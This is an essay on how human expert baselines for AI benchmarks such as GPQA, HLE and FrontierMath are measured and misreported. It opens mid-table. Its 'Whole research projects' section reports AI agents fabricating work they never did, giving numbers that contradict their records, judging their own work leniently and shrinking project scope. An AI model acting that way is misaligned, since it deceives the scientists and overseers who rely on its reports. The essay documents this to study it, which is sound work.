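| Average of the five | 60% |
| Best of the five | About 66%, through luck alone |
| Questions that at least three got right | 68% |
| Questions that at least one got right | 99% |

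A model scoring 75% would beat the first three baselines and score far below the fourth. The example exaggerates the spread because real specialists tend to fail on the same hard questions, but published baselines do differ in this way.

### GPQA's competing figures

Rein and colleagues got their human scores for GPQA from the two specialists and three outsiders who checked each question. The experts earned almost $100 an hour on average. A specialist spent about 15 minutes on each question, according to a rough breakdown of the costs. The outsiders, who could earn large bonuses for correct answers, spent over 35 minutes.

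On all the questions Rein and colleagues collected, before any filtering, the specialists chose the answer marked correct 65% of the time. The outsiders chose it 34% of the time, not far above the 25% expected from guessing.

The 74% figure is the specialists' 65%, adjusted for their own mistakes. In about a quarter of the cases where a specialist disagreed with the answer key, their comments showed that they had made a mistake. Counting those cases as agreement adds a quarter of 35 points, or about nine. The adjustment corrects for flaws in the experts' answers, although *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* describes it as leaving out questions that the experts found flawed. The 74% is an estimate of the share of questions with a sound answer key. Nobody scored 74% on the exam, so it makes little sense as a score for a model to beat.

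If the other 26% of the questions were faulty and the specialists never matched the key on them, their 65% score means they got about 88% of the sound questions right (0.65/0.74). Faulty questions may therefore explain much of their apparent weakness. Comparing a model's raw score with theirs is still fair, because both are graded with the same key, but only if both answered the same questions.

#### Why 81% is probably too high

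The 81% is the same specialists' score on the Diamond questions alone. A question entered Diamond only if at least one of its two specialists answered it correctly, so the specialists could not have scored below 50%, however weak they were.

LabIndex gives the human baseline as 81.3%, or 322 correct answers out of 396. Both specialists must then have been right on 124 questions and only one on the other 74. The score therefore depends heavily on how many questions of each kind the selection rule included.

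Keeping only the questions that specialists answered correctly inflates their score. Suppose every specialist has a 65% chance of answering each question correctly, and the organisers keep only the questions that two specialists both got right. Those two then score 100% on the remaining questions, but a new specialist would still average 65%.

The filter also removed faulty questions, which would help new specialists too. But it kept questions that outsiders failed, which may have made the set harder. A new group would probably score between 65% and 81%.

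OpenAI tested such a group in 2024. *Learning to reason with LLMs*, its announcement of the o1 model, says it recruited experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. The text doesn't give their score or say how many experts there were, how long they had or what tools they could use. Human Progress' *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* quotes a news report that puts their score at just under 70%. We would expect a lower score like this if selection had inflated the 81%, but OpenAI's experts may also have had less time or specialties that matched the questions less closely.

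| Figure | Whose answers | Questions | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34% | Skilled people from other fields, with web access | Full set | Average score |
| 65% | Specialists in the field | Full set | Average score |
| 74% | The same specialists | Full set | Estimated share of questions with a sound key |
| 81% | The same specialists | Diamond | Average score on questions that their own answers helped to select |
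| About 70% | PhD holders recruited by OpenAI | Diamond | Score of a new group, under undisclosed conditions |

People often attach these figures to the wrong set of questions. For example, Artificial Analysis describes Diamond as 198 questions on which experts score 65% and skilled non-experts 34%. The 34% figure can't be right for Diamond, because a question qualified only if most of the non-experts who tried it got it wrong. At most one in three could have answered each question correctly, so their score on the set can't be above 33.3%.

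#### Did o1 beat the experts?

o1 scored 77.3% on Diamond in September 2024. OpenAI compared this with its own recruits and announced that o1 was the first model to surpass human experts on the test. The next month, Anthropic printed the same 77.3% beside an expert score of 81.2%, which left o1 four points short. Neither company misreported o1's score. They had used different baselines.

Both comparisons were fairly uncertain. With 198 questions, a score of 77.3% has a margin of error of about six points, so o1's true accuracy might have equaled the higher baseline. Its lead over the lower baseline was only slightly larger than that margin, before allowing for any uncertainty in the human score.

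o1's average also combined very different subject scores: 92.8% in physics, 69.2% in biology and 64.7% in chemistry. OpenAI published no human scores by subject, but if its PhD holders scored about 70% in each, o1 easily beat the physicists and did no better than the biologists or chemists.

By June 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 86.4%, above every expert figure, so the choice of baseline can change the date when models overtook experts by nine months at most. The choice also affects how large their lead looks. LabIndex puts the top models 24 points above PhD experts, but their lead over the 81.3% baseline on the same page is only 13 points.

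OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 scored 92% on GPQA, while GPT-4 scored 39% when the benchmark was released in November 2023, "below the expert baseline of 70%". But Rein and colleagues reported expert scores of 65%, 74% and 81% at the time. The 70% probably comes from OpenAI's own test in 2024, though readers can't confirm this from the announcement.

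### Humanity's Last Exam has no published expert score

The paper that introduced HLE gives no score for any person or group taking the exam, so it doesn't support the common claim that human experts score around 90%. Phan and colleagues report models' scores and how often reviewers disagreed with the answer key. The results in the *Nature* version, *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*, also cover only models.

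It isn't clear where the 90% came from. Someone may have misread the paper's abstract, which mentions accuracy above 90%, but for AI models on MMLU, an older exam. Or they may have subtracted the 15.4% disagreement rate from 100% to get an expert score of about 85%, then rounded up. That calculation would be wrong even without the rounding, because the reviewers were checking the answer key and could hear the question writers' replies, whereas exam takers can't discuss the answers with the author.

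A score of 90% would also be above the ceiling of about 85% that the same disagreement rate implies.

The exam's organisers recruited students from top American universities to solve a sample of the questions in full. They used the answers to find errors in the exam rather than to measure human performance, and the paper doesn't report how many questions the students got right.

Any expert score on HLE would depend heavily on what "expert" means. About 7% of the questions are chemistry. A chemist who got 80% of those and 5% of the rest right (invented figures) would score about 10% overall, not much better than o1's 8.0%.

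At the other extreme, researchers could give each question to a specialist in its exact topic. That is closer to what Phan and colleagues mean by a gap between models and the "expert human frontier". Each question's writer believed they knew the answer, so the frontier is the combined knowledge of nearly 1,000 contributors, which no individual could match.

Until someone tests human experts on HLE, its scores can show which models are better and roughly how far they are from the exam's ceiling, but not whether they have surpassed human experts. Until then, no one can check a forecast that models will surpass experts on HLE.

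### Eight teams take on FrontierMath

Epoch AI ran a human test for FrontierMath. It invited mathematicians to sign up for a contest in Cambridge, Massachusetts, on 30 March 2025, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath competition*. About forty people took part. Some had PhDs, and others were undergraduates with very strong competition records. They formed eight teams of four or five and had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could search the web and write code, but could not use generative AI or consult anyone outside their team.

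Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* reports the results alongside those of OpenAI's o4-mini, run at its medium reasoning setting.

| Test-taker | Problems solved out of 23 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest to strongest team | 3 to 6 | 13–26% |
| Average team | 4.4 | 19% |
| o4-mini | 5 | 22% |
| All teams combined | 8 | 35% |

o4-mini beat the average team by less than one problem, which on a test of 23 is no real difference. It also solved nothing that every team had missed.

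The combined score counts a problem as solved if any of the eight teams got it right, which favors people by giving them eight tries to the model's one. The average team score puts people at a disadvantage, because no team had specialists in all four advanced areas (topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics and number theory). Epoch AI judged that fair human performance in the contest was about 20–30%.

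Epoch AI then estimated a baseline for the whole exam. About 70% of the contest problems came from the hardest of the exam's three tiers, compared with 40% of the full set. Reweighting the results by tier raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined score to 52%. Epoch AI settled on a baseline of 30–50%.

Epoch AI itself doubted this reweighting, which gives o4-mini about 37% even though the model scored only 19% on the full exam. If the reweighting inflated the teams' scores by the same proportion, the human range would be about 15–27%. Epoch AI had also chosen problems that needed less background knowledge or suited the people taking part, so the teams would probably have done worse on a random selection.

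More time would probably have helped the teams. They had four and a half hours for 23 problems, which is under 12 minutes each if a team took them one at a time. Participants who answered a survey had spent an average of about 40 minutes on their favourite problem alone, while o4-mini took 5 to 20 minutes per problem.

Epoch AI thought models would probably clearly exceed the 30–50% human range by the end of 2025. The best score then was 40.7%, within that range. Models have since reached 94%, but on a corrected version of the exam that no human team has taken in a published test. If a third of the contest problems had faulty answer keys, as Epoch AI found for the exam as a whole, the human range would rise to about 45–75%. Models would still be well ahead, though by a smaller margin.

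### Panels of five on BioMysteryBench

Anthropic used a different design for BioMysteryBench, a set of 99 questions about real biological data. Typical questions are which gene researchers switched off in a set of samples and which human organ some cells came from. The answers come from facts about the experiment, so a question can have a known answer even if no expert can work it out from the data.

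In Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026), up to five specialists tried each question. At least one specialist solved 76 of the questions, which Anthropic calls human-solvable. After Anthropic removed four broken questions, 23 remained that none of the specialists had solved. Claude Mythos Preview did best on those 23, solving an average of 30%, or about seven questions, over five attempts. Anthropic concluded that current models perform on par with human experts, and that Claude outperforms panels of five experts on some of the hardest problems.

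The result on the 23 hard questions is impressive, but the comparison with the expert panel is lopsided. Anthropic picked those questions because the experts had failed them, so the panel's score is zero by definition, and any model that solved even one would beat it.

The experts may also have missed some of the 23 through bad luck. Suppose each expert had a 25% chance of solving each question. All five would then fail on about 24% of the questions (0.75⁵), or 23 out of 99. A sixth, equally skilled expert would solve about a quarter of those 23, close to Mythos Preview's 30%. Real questions vary in difficulty, so luck probably explains fewer of the failures than this example suggests, but a panel of five can't show that a question is beyond human experts. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new benchmark claims Claude can match human experts in bioinformatics* notes that a larger or different panel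 might have solved some of the 23.

The 76 solvable questions favour the experts instead, because the panel scores 100% on them by definition. Claude Opus 4.6 got 77.4% on them and 23.5% on the hard questions, or about 65% overall. Judging whether that is on par with human experts requires the average expert's score, which Anthropic's text doesn't give. If five people tried every question, the average could be as low as 15% (one success on each solvable question) or as high as 77% (five successes on each), so Opus 4.6 could be far ahead of the average expert or well behind.

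Anthropic scored its own models more strictly than the human panel in one respect. It credited the panel if any of the five experts succeeded, but averaged the model's five attempts. Counting any success would have raised Claude's scores, especially on the hard questions. Of the hard questions that Opus 4.6 solved at least once, it solved 44% only once or twice in five attempts. For the solvable questions, the figure was 9%.

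Third-party scores on BioMysteryBench may not be comparable with the human experts' scores or with Anthropic's. Vals AI, which runs the test on many models, counts a refusal triggered by a biology content filter as a failure, so a model could score below the experts in Vals AI's results because of its safety settings.

### A checklist for reported baselines

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests of AI models, lists what a developer should disclose about a human baseline. These items would suit almost any expert exam. The table applies them to Anthropic's April 2026 claim about BioMysteryBench and, for comparison, to the FrontierMath contest.

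| What to report | BioMysteryBench | FrontierMath contest |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | Up to five per question, no total | About forty, in eight teams |
| Qualifications | "Domain experts" | PhDs or very strong competition records, roughly half subject experts in most teams |
| Recruitment | Not stated | Open sign-up, mostly local mathematicians |
| Human scores | Number of questions that at least one expert solved, no average | Range, average and combined score |
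| Time and resources | Not stated | Four and a half hours, with web and code but no AI |
| Differences between the human and AI tests | Not discussed | Discussed, including time and number of tries |

*STREAM (ChemBio)* also asks for a brief reason if the human figure is neither an average nor the same statistic as the model's. This applies to BioMysteryBench, where the human result is the best of up to five people and the model's is an average. Anthropic explains that the 76 questions are those a human could solve. That is a sensible way to sort questions, but Anthropic gives no reason for treating the panel's result as the standard for human experts.

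The claim could still be true despite these omissions. Anthropic may well have the missing numbers, and readers could check most of the claim if it published the average expert's score, the time limit and the tools allowed. OpenAI's 70% expert baseline for GPQA Diamond would do worse on the checklist, because its o1 announcement gives almost no details beyond the experts' qualifications.

Such gaps are common. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. All three included some of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and a few details appeared in none of the reports.

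### Are good baselines too expensive?

Developers can object that specialists are expensive and hard to find. Rein and colleagues spent about $120,000 creating GPQA, not counting their lead researcher's salary. They also found recruitment difficult, because people with the deepest expertise mostly have good jobs and don't need the extra income.

Measuring a human baseline for an existing exam costs less than creating a new exam. At $100 an hour, having three new specialists spend an hour on each of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions would cost about $60,000, which companies that spend billions on computing power can easily afford. The results would largely settle whether the expert score is nearer 70% or 81%.

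Testing people on all 2,500 HLE questions would cost $750,000 on the same terms, but a random sample would be enough. A sample of 300 questions would cost $90,000, less than a fifth of the exam's prize pool, and the margin of error from sampling questions would be about five points. The organisers could then score models on the same 300. They already know nearly 1,000 suitable people, the exam's contributors, who could answer one another's questions within their own fields, as GPQA's specialists did.

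Low pay can also weaken a human baseline. Epoch AI gave $1,000, $800 and $400 to the top three FrontierMath teams and $150 to each of the other participants. If each prize went to a whole team, the total was about $6,000, or roughly $35 per person per hour. This attracted forty capable people for an afternoon, but was perhaps not enough to attract the specialists whom Epoch AI said were missing.

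The objection is much stronger for research-level problems. If each of the 43 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier took a specialist a full working week, three attempts at each would cost over $500,000, and few qualified mathematicians would have a week to spare. STREAM lets a developer in such cases explain why a human test isn't feasible, give another reference point, such as experts' estimates of how people would perform, and describe how it was obtained.

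Once people have taken a test, the developer should report the details, however small its budget. It knows how many people it paid, how long they had and what they scored on average, and could include this in a few sentences.

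## What "expert-level" means beyond the exam

A company that calls its model expert-level may mean that the model outscores the average specialist on a set of questions, or the best specialist in each field. It may also mean that people can rely on the model's answers as they would on a specialist's, or that the model can do a specialist's job. A model can meet any one of these standards and fail the next. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath contest, for example, o4-mini narrowly beat the average team but not the strongest.

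Suppose a model answers 95 of 100 questions correctly and the best specialist answers 85. The model gives its five wrong answers as confidently as its correct ones, while the specialist says which 15 she doesn't know. Someone who can't check the answers gets five hidden errors from the model and none from the specialist, so may be better off with the specialist despite her lower score.

Even perfect dependability wouldn't be enough to do a job, because a job also involves deciding what needs to be done. A calculator is more dependable at arithmetic than any accountant, but it can't decide which figures to add.

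A model with a modest exam score may still be able to do expert work. The specialists who tested GPQA's questions were presumably good at their jobs, yet they matched the answer key only 65% of the time.

### Beating the best specialists

The leading models' GPQA scores are above every published expert average, but those averages are little guide to how the best people in each field would score. Theoretical physics has better evidence. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems from specialists in 11 areas. Many contributors adapted a calculation they had already published, for example by moving it from five-dimensional spacetime to four, so that nobody could look up the answer. A world expert without AI would need about a day or less for a typical problem, and experts in neighbouring fields would need much longer. Unlike HLE, the benchmark does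 not exclude problems that models could solve when it was compiled.

GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 problems with web search and code, at an average cost of under $3 each. Without web search it solved 46, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 46 with or without it. Chandra and colleagues conclude that some models may already surpass the best human researchers at concrete calculations.

No people took the test, but the contributors' own mistakes give some idea of how they would have done. The team at first gave Astra a score of nearly 90%, according to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026), which means its answers differed from the key on five or six of the 50 problems. When the contributors rechecked their solutions, they found that Astra had missed only one. So specialists had made subtle errors on roughly one in ten of their own problems.

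This is good evidence that Astra matches the best specialists at such calculations, though the contributors may have checked these answers less carefully than they would check a paper. Any mistake that Astra shared with a contributor would also have gone unnoticed. Some contributors used AI to help solve their problems. Each model took the test only once, and with 50 problems, Astra's true accuracy could be as low as about 90%.

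Scores on another physics test, CritPt, had suggested that models were much weaker. Hugging Face's *physics-intern* (2026) reports that the best score on its 70 research-level problems was 30.6% in May 2026. Chandra and colleagues think their own problems are harder on average than CritPt's. Astra is newer than the models in that comparison, but faulty marking may also have lowered the scores. For *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), Ansari, Sun and colleagues had experts re-grade leading physics tests, and concluded that the evaluations were broken and that models had nearly saturated the tests.

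### Dependability

Humanity's First Exam, by Kelly and colleagues, measures how consistently models answer easy questions. In one question, the model must look at a picture of coffee mugs and count the ones in front that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The five best models were nearly perfect on a single try, but averaged only about 86% when they had to succeed on all four attempts at a family of related questions.

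Much of this drop comes from errors compounding. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time (0.97⁴). On a job with 20 such steps, it would get everything right 54% of the time, unless someone caught the errors along the way.

The exam exaggerates how often models fail at ordinary simple tasks. At least one of five models had to answer each starting question wrong at least once in four tries, and reviewers kept only questions on which a failure would look absurd. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so models would probably fail less often at a job that involves only text.

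Partial credit can hide a similar problem on harder questions. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) tested models on 615 business questions and gave GPT-5.4 a score of 87.2% under standard marking, but only 47.6% when an answer had to be complete. These scores can be consistent because a model that gets each part of a five-part answer right 87% of the time will get all five right about half the time.

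Dependable specialists also know when they might be wrong. For HLE, Scale Labs reports calibration error, the gap between models' stated confidence and their accuracy. When the exam came out, models scored below 10% with calibration errors above 80 points. A later model on the text-only leaderboard scored 37.7%, but its calibration error was still 57 points. Because the organisers chose questions that models had got wrong, the exam makes models look more overconfident than they would on typical questions. Even so, a 57-point error falls far short of a specialist's ability to recognise what she doesn't know.

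### From exam questions to research tasks

*FrontierScience* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-part test that OpenAI built to compare exam skill with research skill. The Olympiad set has 100 short-answer questions written by former medallists and coaches from international science olympiads. The Research set has 60 tasks that scientists might meet in their own work, each of which should take at least three to five hours. One task is to explain how changing certain nitrogen atoms in a dye molecule affects its electronic structure and reactivity. GPT-5 marks each Research answer out of ten, and seven is a pass.

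When OpenAI released the test in December 2025, GPT-5.2 scored 77% on the Olympiad questions and 25% on the Research tasks. Some of this gap may come from the pass mark. For example, a model whose marks average 6 with a standard deviation of 1.5 (invented figures) would pass about 25% of the time. If its average rose to 7.5, it would pass about 63% of the time. A fairly small improvement in the answers can therefore more than double the score.

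The Research score has more than doubled since launch. Apodex, a developer of AI research agents, reported 46.7% on the Research tasks and 87.4% on the Olympiad questions for its 1.0 system. In August 2026 it reported 63.3% on the Research tasks for a team of agents running version 1.1. OpenAI had tested models without web browsing, so the two companies' scores aren't directly comparable, but the launch score is clearly out of date as a measure of what AI can do.

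No people took FrontierScience, so nobody knows whether a specialist would score above or below 63%. A perfect score would also leave much of research untested, because a scientist has already chosen and written each problem. OpenAI acknowledges that the test doesn't assess how models come up with new hypotheses or work with real experiments, and says the most important measure is the discoveries AI helps make.

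### Executive decisions

The AI company Sovrano AI tested models on business decisions in *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026). Forty-seven experts wrote 413 tasks based on cases from their own careers. Two experts marked each answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as reasoning, and against a checklist written by the task's author. A model "solved" a task if its answer averaged at least 3 and met at least 60% of the checklist.

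| | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 56.9% | 51.3% | 92.4% |
| Average mark out of 5 | 4.14 | 3.91 | 4.33 |
| Share of checklist met | 61.9% | 58.4% | 94.9% |

The human column covers only 33 tasks. The experts' average mark was slightly higher than Fable 5's, so most of the gap in tasks solved comes from the checklist. The experts had also written the questions and their checklists, so they would naturally cover the points they had listed. Another expert in the same field would probably have missed some of those points, just as a new specialist would probably have scored below 81% on GPQA Diamond.

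The way the experts developed the tasks also put the models at a disadvantage. The experts had to keep rewriting the question or checklist until Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, met no more than 60% of the checklist. This took about 30 attempts on average. An expert could pass this filter by listing less obvious requirements, which would make the checklist harder for other test-takers too.

When other experts ranked the answers without knowing who wrote them, they still put the human expert's answer first 74% of the time, ahead of all six models. So the experts probably did better than these models, but by less than the solve rates suggest. The study didn't include GPT-6 Astra or any newer model.

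### Whole research projects

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a scientist's job. Ten scientists, most of them with ties to American national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to published or recent papers. One was to find out how much hardware noise a quantum computing method can tolerate. Nine AI agents each wrote a paper on every project, with access to the original paper, its code and data, and the internet, and with no time limit.

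None of the 135 papers met all the scientists' conditions, and 114 failed the honesty check. The most common problems were claims of work the agent had never done and numbers that contradicted its own records. Agents also tended to check their own work too leniently and reduce the scope of the project. GPT-6 Astra passed the honesty check on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on six and Claude Opus 5.5 on four. The other six agents failed it on all of theirs.

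The zero is partly due to strict marking, since a paper failed if it missed a single condition. Lee and colleagues also have no human comparison. If scientists had written the follow-ups under the same rules, some of their papers would probably have failed too. GPT-6 Astra judged the papers and was also one of the models being tested. According to Inc. Russia, scientists always agreed with its verdicts on the direction of the research, but agreed with its verdicts on scientific quality only about two-thirds of the time.

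Strict marking does less to excuse the honesty failures, because a paper that reports experiments nobody ran would be unacceptable anywhere. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) cites one study in which coding agents produced invented or invalid results in about 80% of the cases inspected, and another in which agents handled the engineering competently but the original authors rejected both of the resulting papers. *Beyond fabrication* also warns that most such evidence comes from expert review or a single AI judge, with little checking of individual claims.

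### Why mathematics carried over

In mathematics research, by contrast, AI has already gone beyond what specialists could do, at least in proving stated theorems. Chandra and colleagues note that AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem and a long-standing conjecture about percolation, the study of how connections spread through a random network. Kelly and colleagues mention a computer-checked proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis. No mathematician had managed any of these.

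Todd had given AI only a 7% chance of such a result by December 2027. He had thought there might be a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and having new insights. Someone who had treated high FrontierMath scores as a sign that new theorems were coming would have made a better forecast.

There is still some gap between answering exam questions and solving open research problems. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five models on 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026, most posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Bloom chose conjectures that seemed the hardest and most interesting. Each model had one attempt at each conjecture, with a budget of $300, and had to write its proof in Lean, a language that lets software check every step. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra settled two conjectures, or 3%, and the other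 four models settled none. OpenAI reports that Astra scores 98% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, whose problems have known answers.

The score fell from 98% to 3%, but human specialists had scored zero on the same 68 conjectures. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra settled three more, for a total of five. One of the five dates from 1931 and concerns how tightly whole numbers can be packed so that no two groups of them have the same sum. By 29 October, people and AI systems together had solved 17 of the problems, according to Epoch AI (2026).

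Skill in mathematics may have carried over from exams to research because answers can be checked. Developers can reward a model for correct proofs in training, and a model can test its work as it goes. Checking also keeps failed attempts from wasting readers' time. Astra used up its budget on the conjectures it couldn't settle, but nobody had to read a wrong proof. The agents in *Into the Unknown* had no such check and wrote papers based on their failed work.

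But software that checks each step can't be the whole explanation. In the second round of First Proof, a test built on unpublished theorems, AI systems wrote their proofs in ordinary mathematical prose. Adamczewski and Bloom report that expert referees passed at least one proof for seven of the ten problems. And Astra failed on 63 of the 68 conjectures, even though software could have confirmed a proof of any of them.

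Mathematics also has a larger stock of precisely stated questions than physics. Chandra and colleagues point out that physicists must first build a theory, ask the right question about it and turn that question into a calculation. Only the calculation has an answer that software can check. In their experience, models are poor at choosing interesting problems and at switching to an easier one when stuck. That could explain why AI had made no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by the time they wrote, although it could do nearly all the calculations they set. Mathematicians face a similar difficulty, since finding the right statement can be harder than proving it.

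Mathematics also has the advantage of needing no laboratory. OpenAI's *Can AI help scientists identify promising drug candidates?* describes a test on 99 problems from published drug research, with answers that researchers had already measured or calculated. GPT-6.2 Astra earned 84.5% of the credit. The earlier GPT-6 Astra did best at working out molecular structures and explaining evidence, and did worse at choosing compounds and predicting their properties. These answers can be checked, as in mathematics, but a model can't always deduce a measurement it hasn't been given.

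Checkable answers, ready-made questions and the lack of experiments probably explain a good part of AI's success in mathematics. Theoretical computer science shares these advantages, and AI has done well there too. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that Astra produced results in coding theory, quantum complexity and lattice cryptography. Most specialists' jobs lack at least one of these advantages.

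### Do exam scores predict other abilities?

HLE's organisers write on Scale Labs' leaderboard page that a high score would demonstrate expert-level performance on closed-ended questions but "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities".

One can reply that models with high exam scores tend to do well at other things too. *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models* (2026) compared 34 models' GPQA scores with their scores on a set of software repairs. The best-fitting line was

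GPQA = 0.513 × software score + 46.4

On average, a model that scored ten points higher on software repairs scored about five points higher on GPQA, although repairing programs and answering science questions are quite different tasks. This correlation is why an index of general ability can work, and why a rise in exam scores is some evidence of progress on other kinds of tasks.

However, the relation is much weaker among strong models. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro were three points apart on software repairs (73.3% and 76.2%) but 21 points apart on GPQA (71.0% and 91.9%). From GPT-5 to GPT-5.2, the GPQA score rose by more than six points, while the score on FrontierScience's Research tasks stayed at 25%.

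Once models saturate an exam, their scores are an even weaker guide to how they differ on other work. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly higher than GPT-5.5 on GPQA but solved 26.9% of the EuroExec tasks, about half as many as GPT-5.5. Claude Fable 5 is about three points behind GPT-6 Astra on GPQA. In *Into the Unknown*, Astra passed the honesty check on 11 papers and Fable 5 on none, though Astra was marking its own work.

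Training for a particular test can also make the score a poor guide to a model's broader ability. *FrontierMat* (2026) reports that extra training in materials science raised a small open model from 36.7% to 55.4% on a set of materials research problems. GPT-6 Astra scored 53.7%, which is not significantly different, but the small model is probably not as good as Astra at everything else.

Even a strong correlation between exam scores and quality of work would only help predict which model does better work, not whether that work is good enough for a particular job. To find that out, an employer would have to give the model and some specialists the same tasks, and have people judge the results without knowing who produced them.
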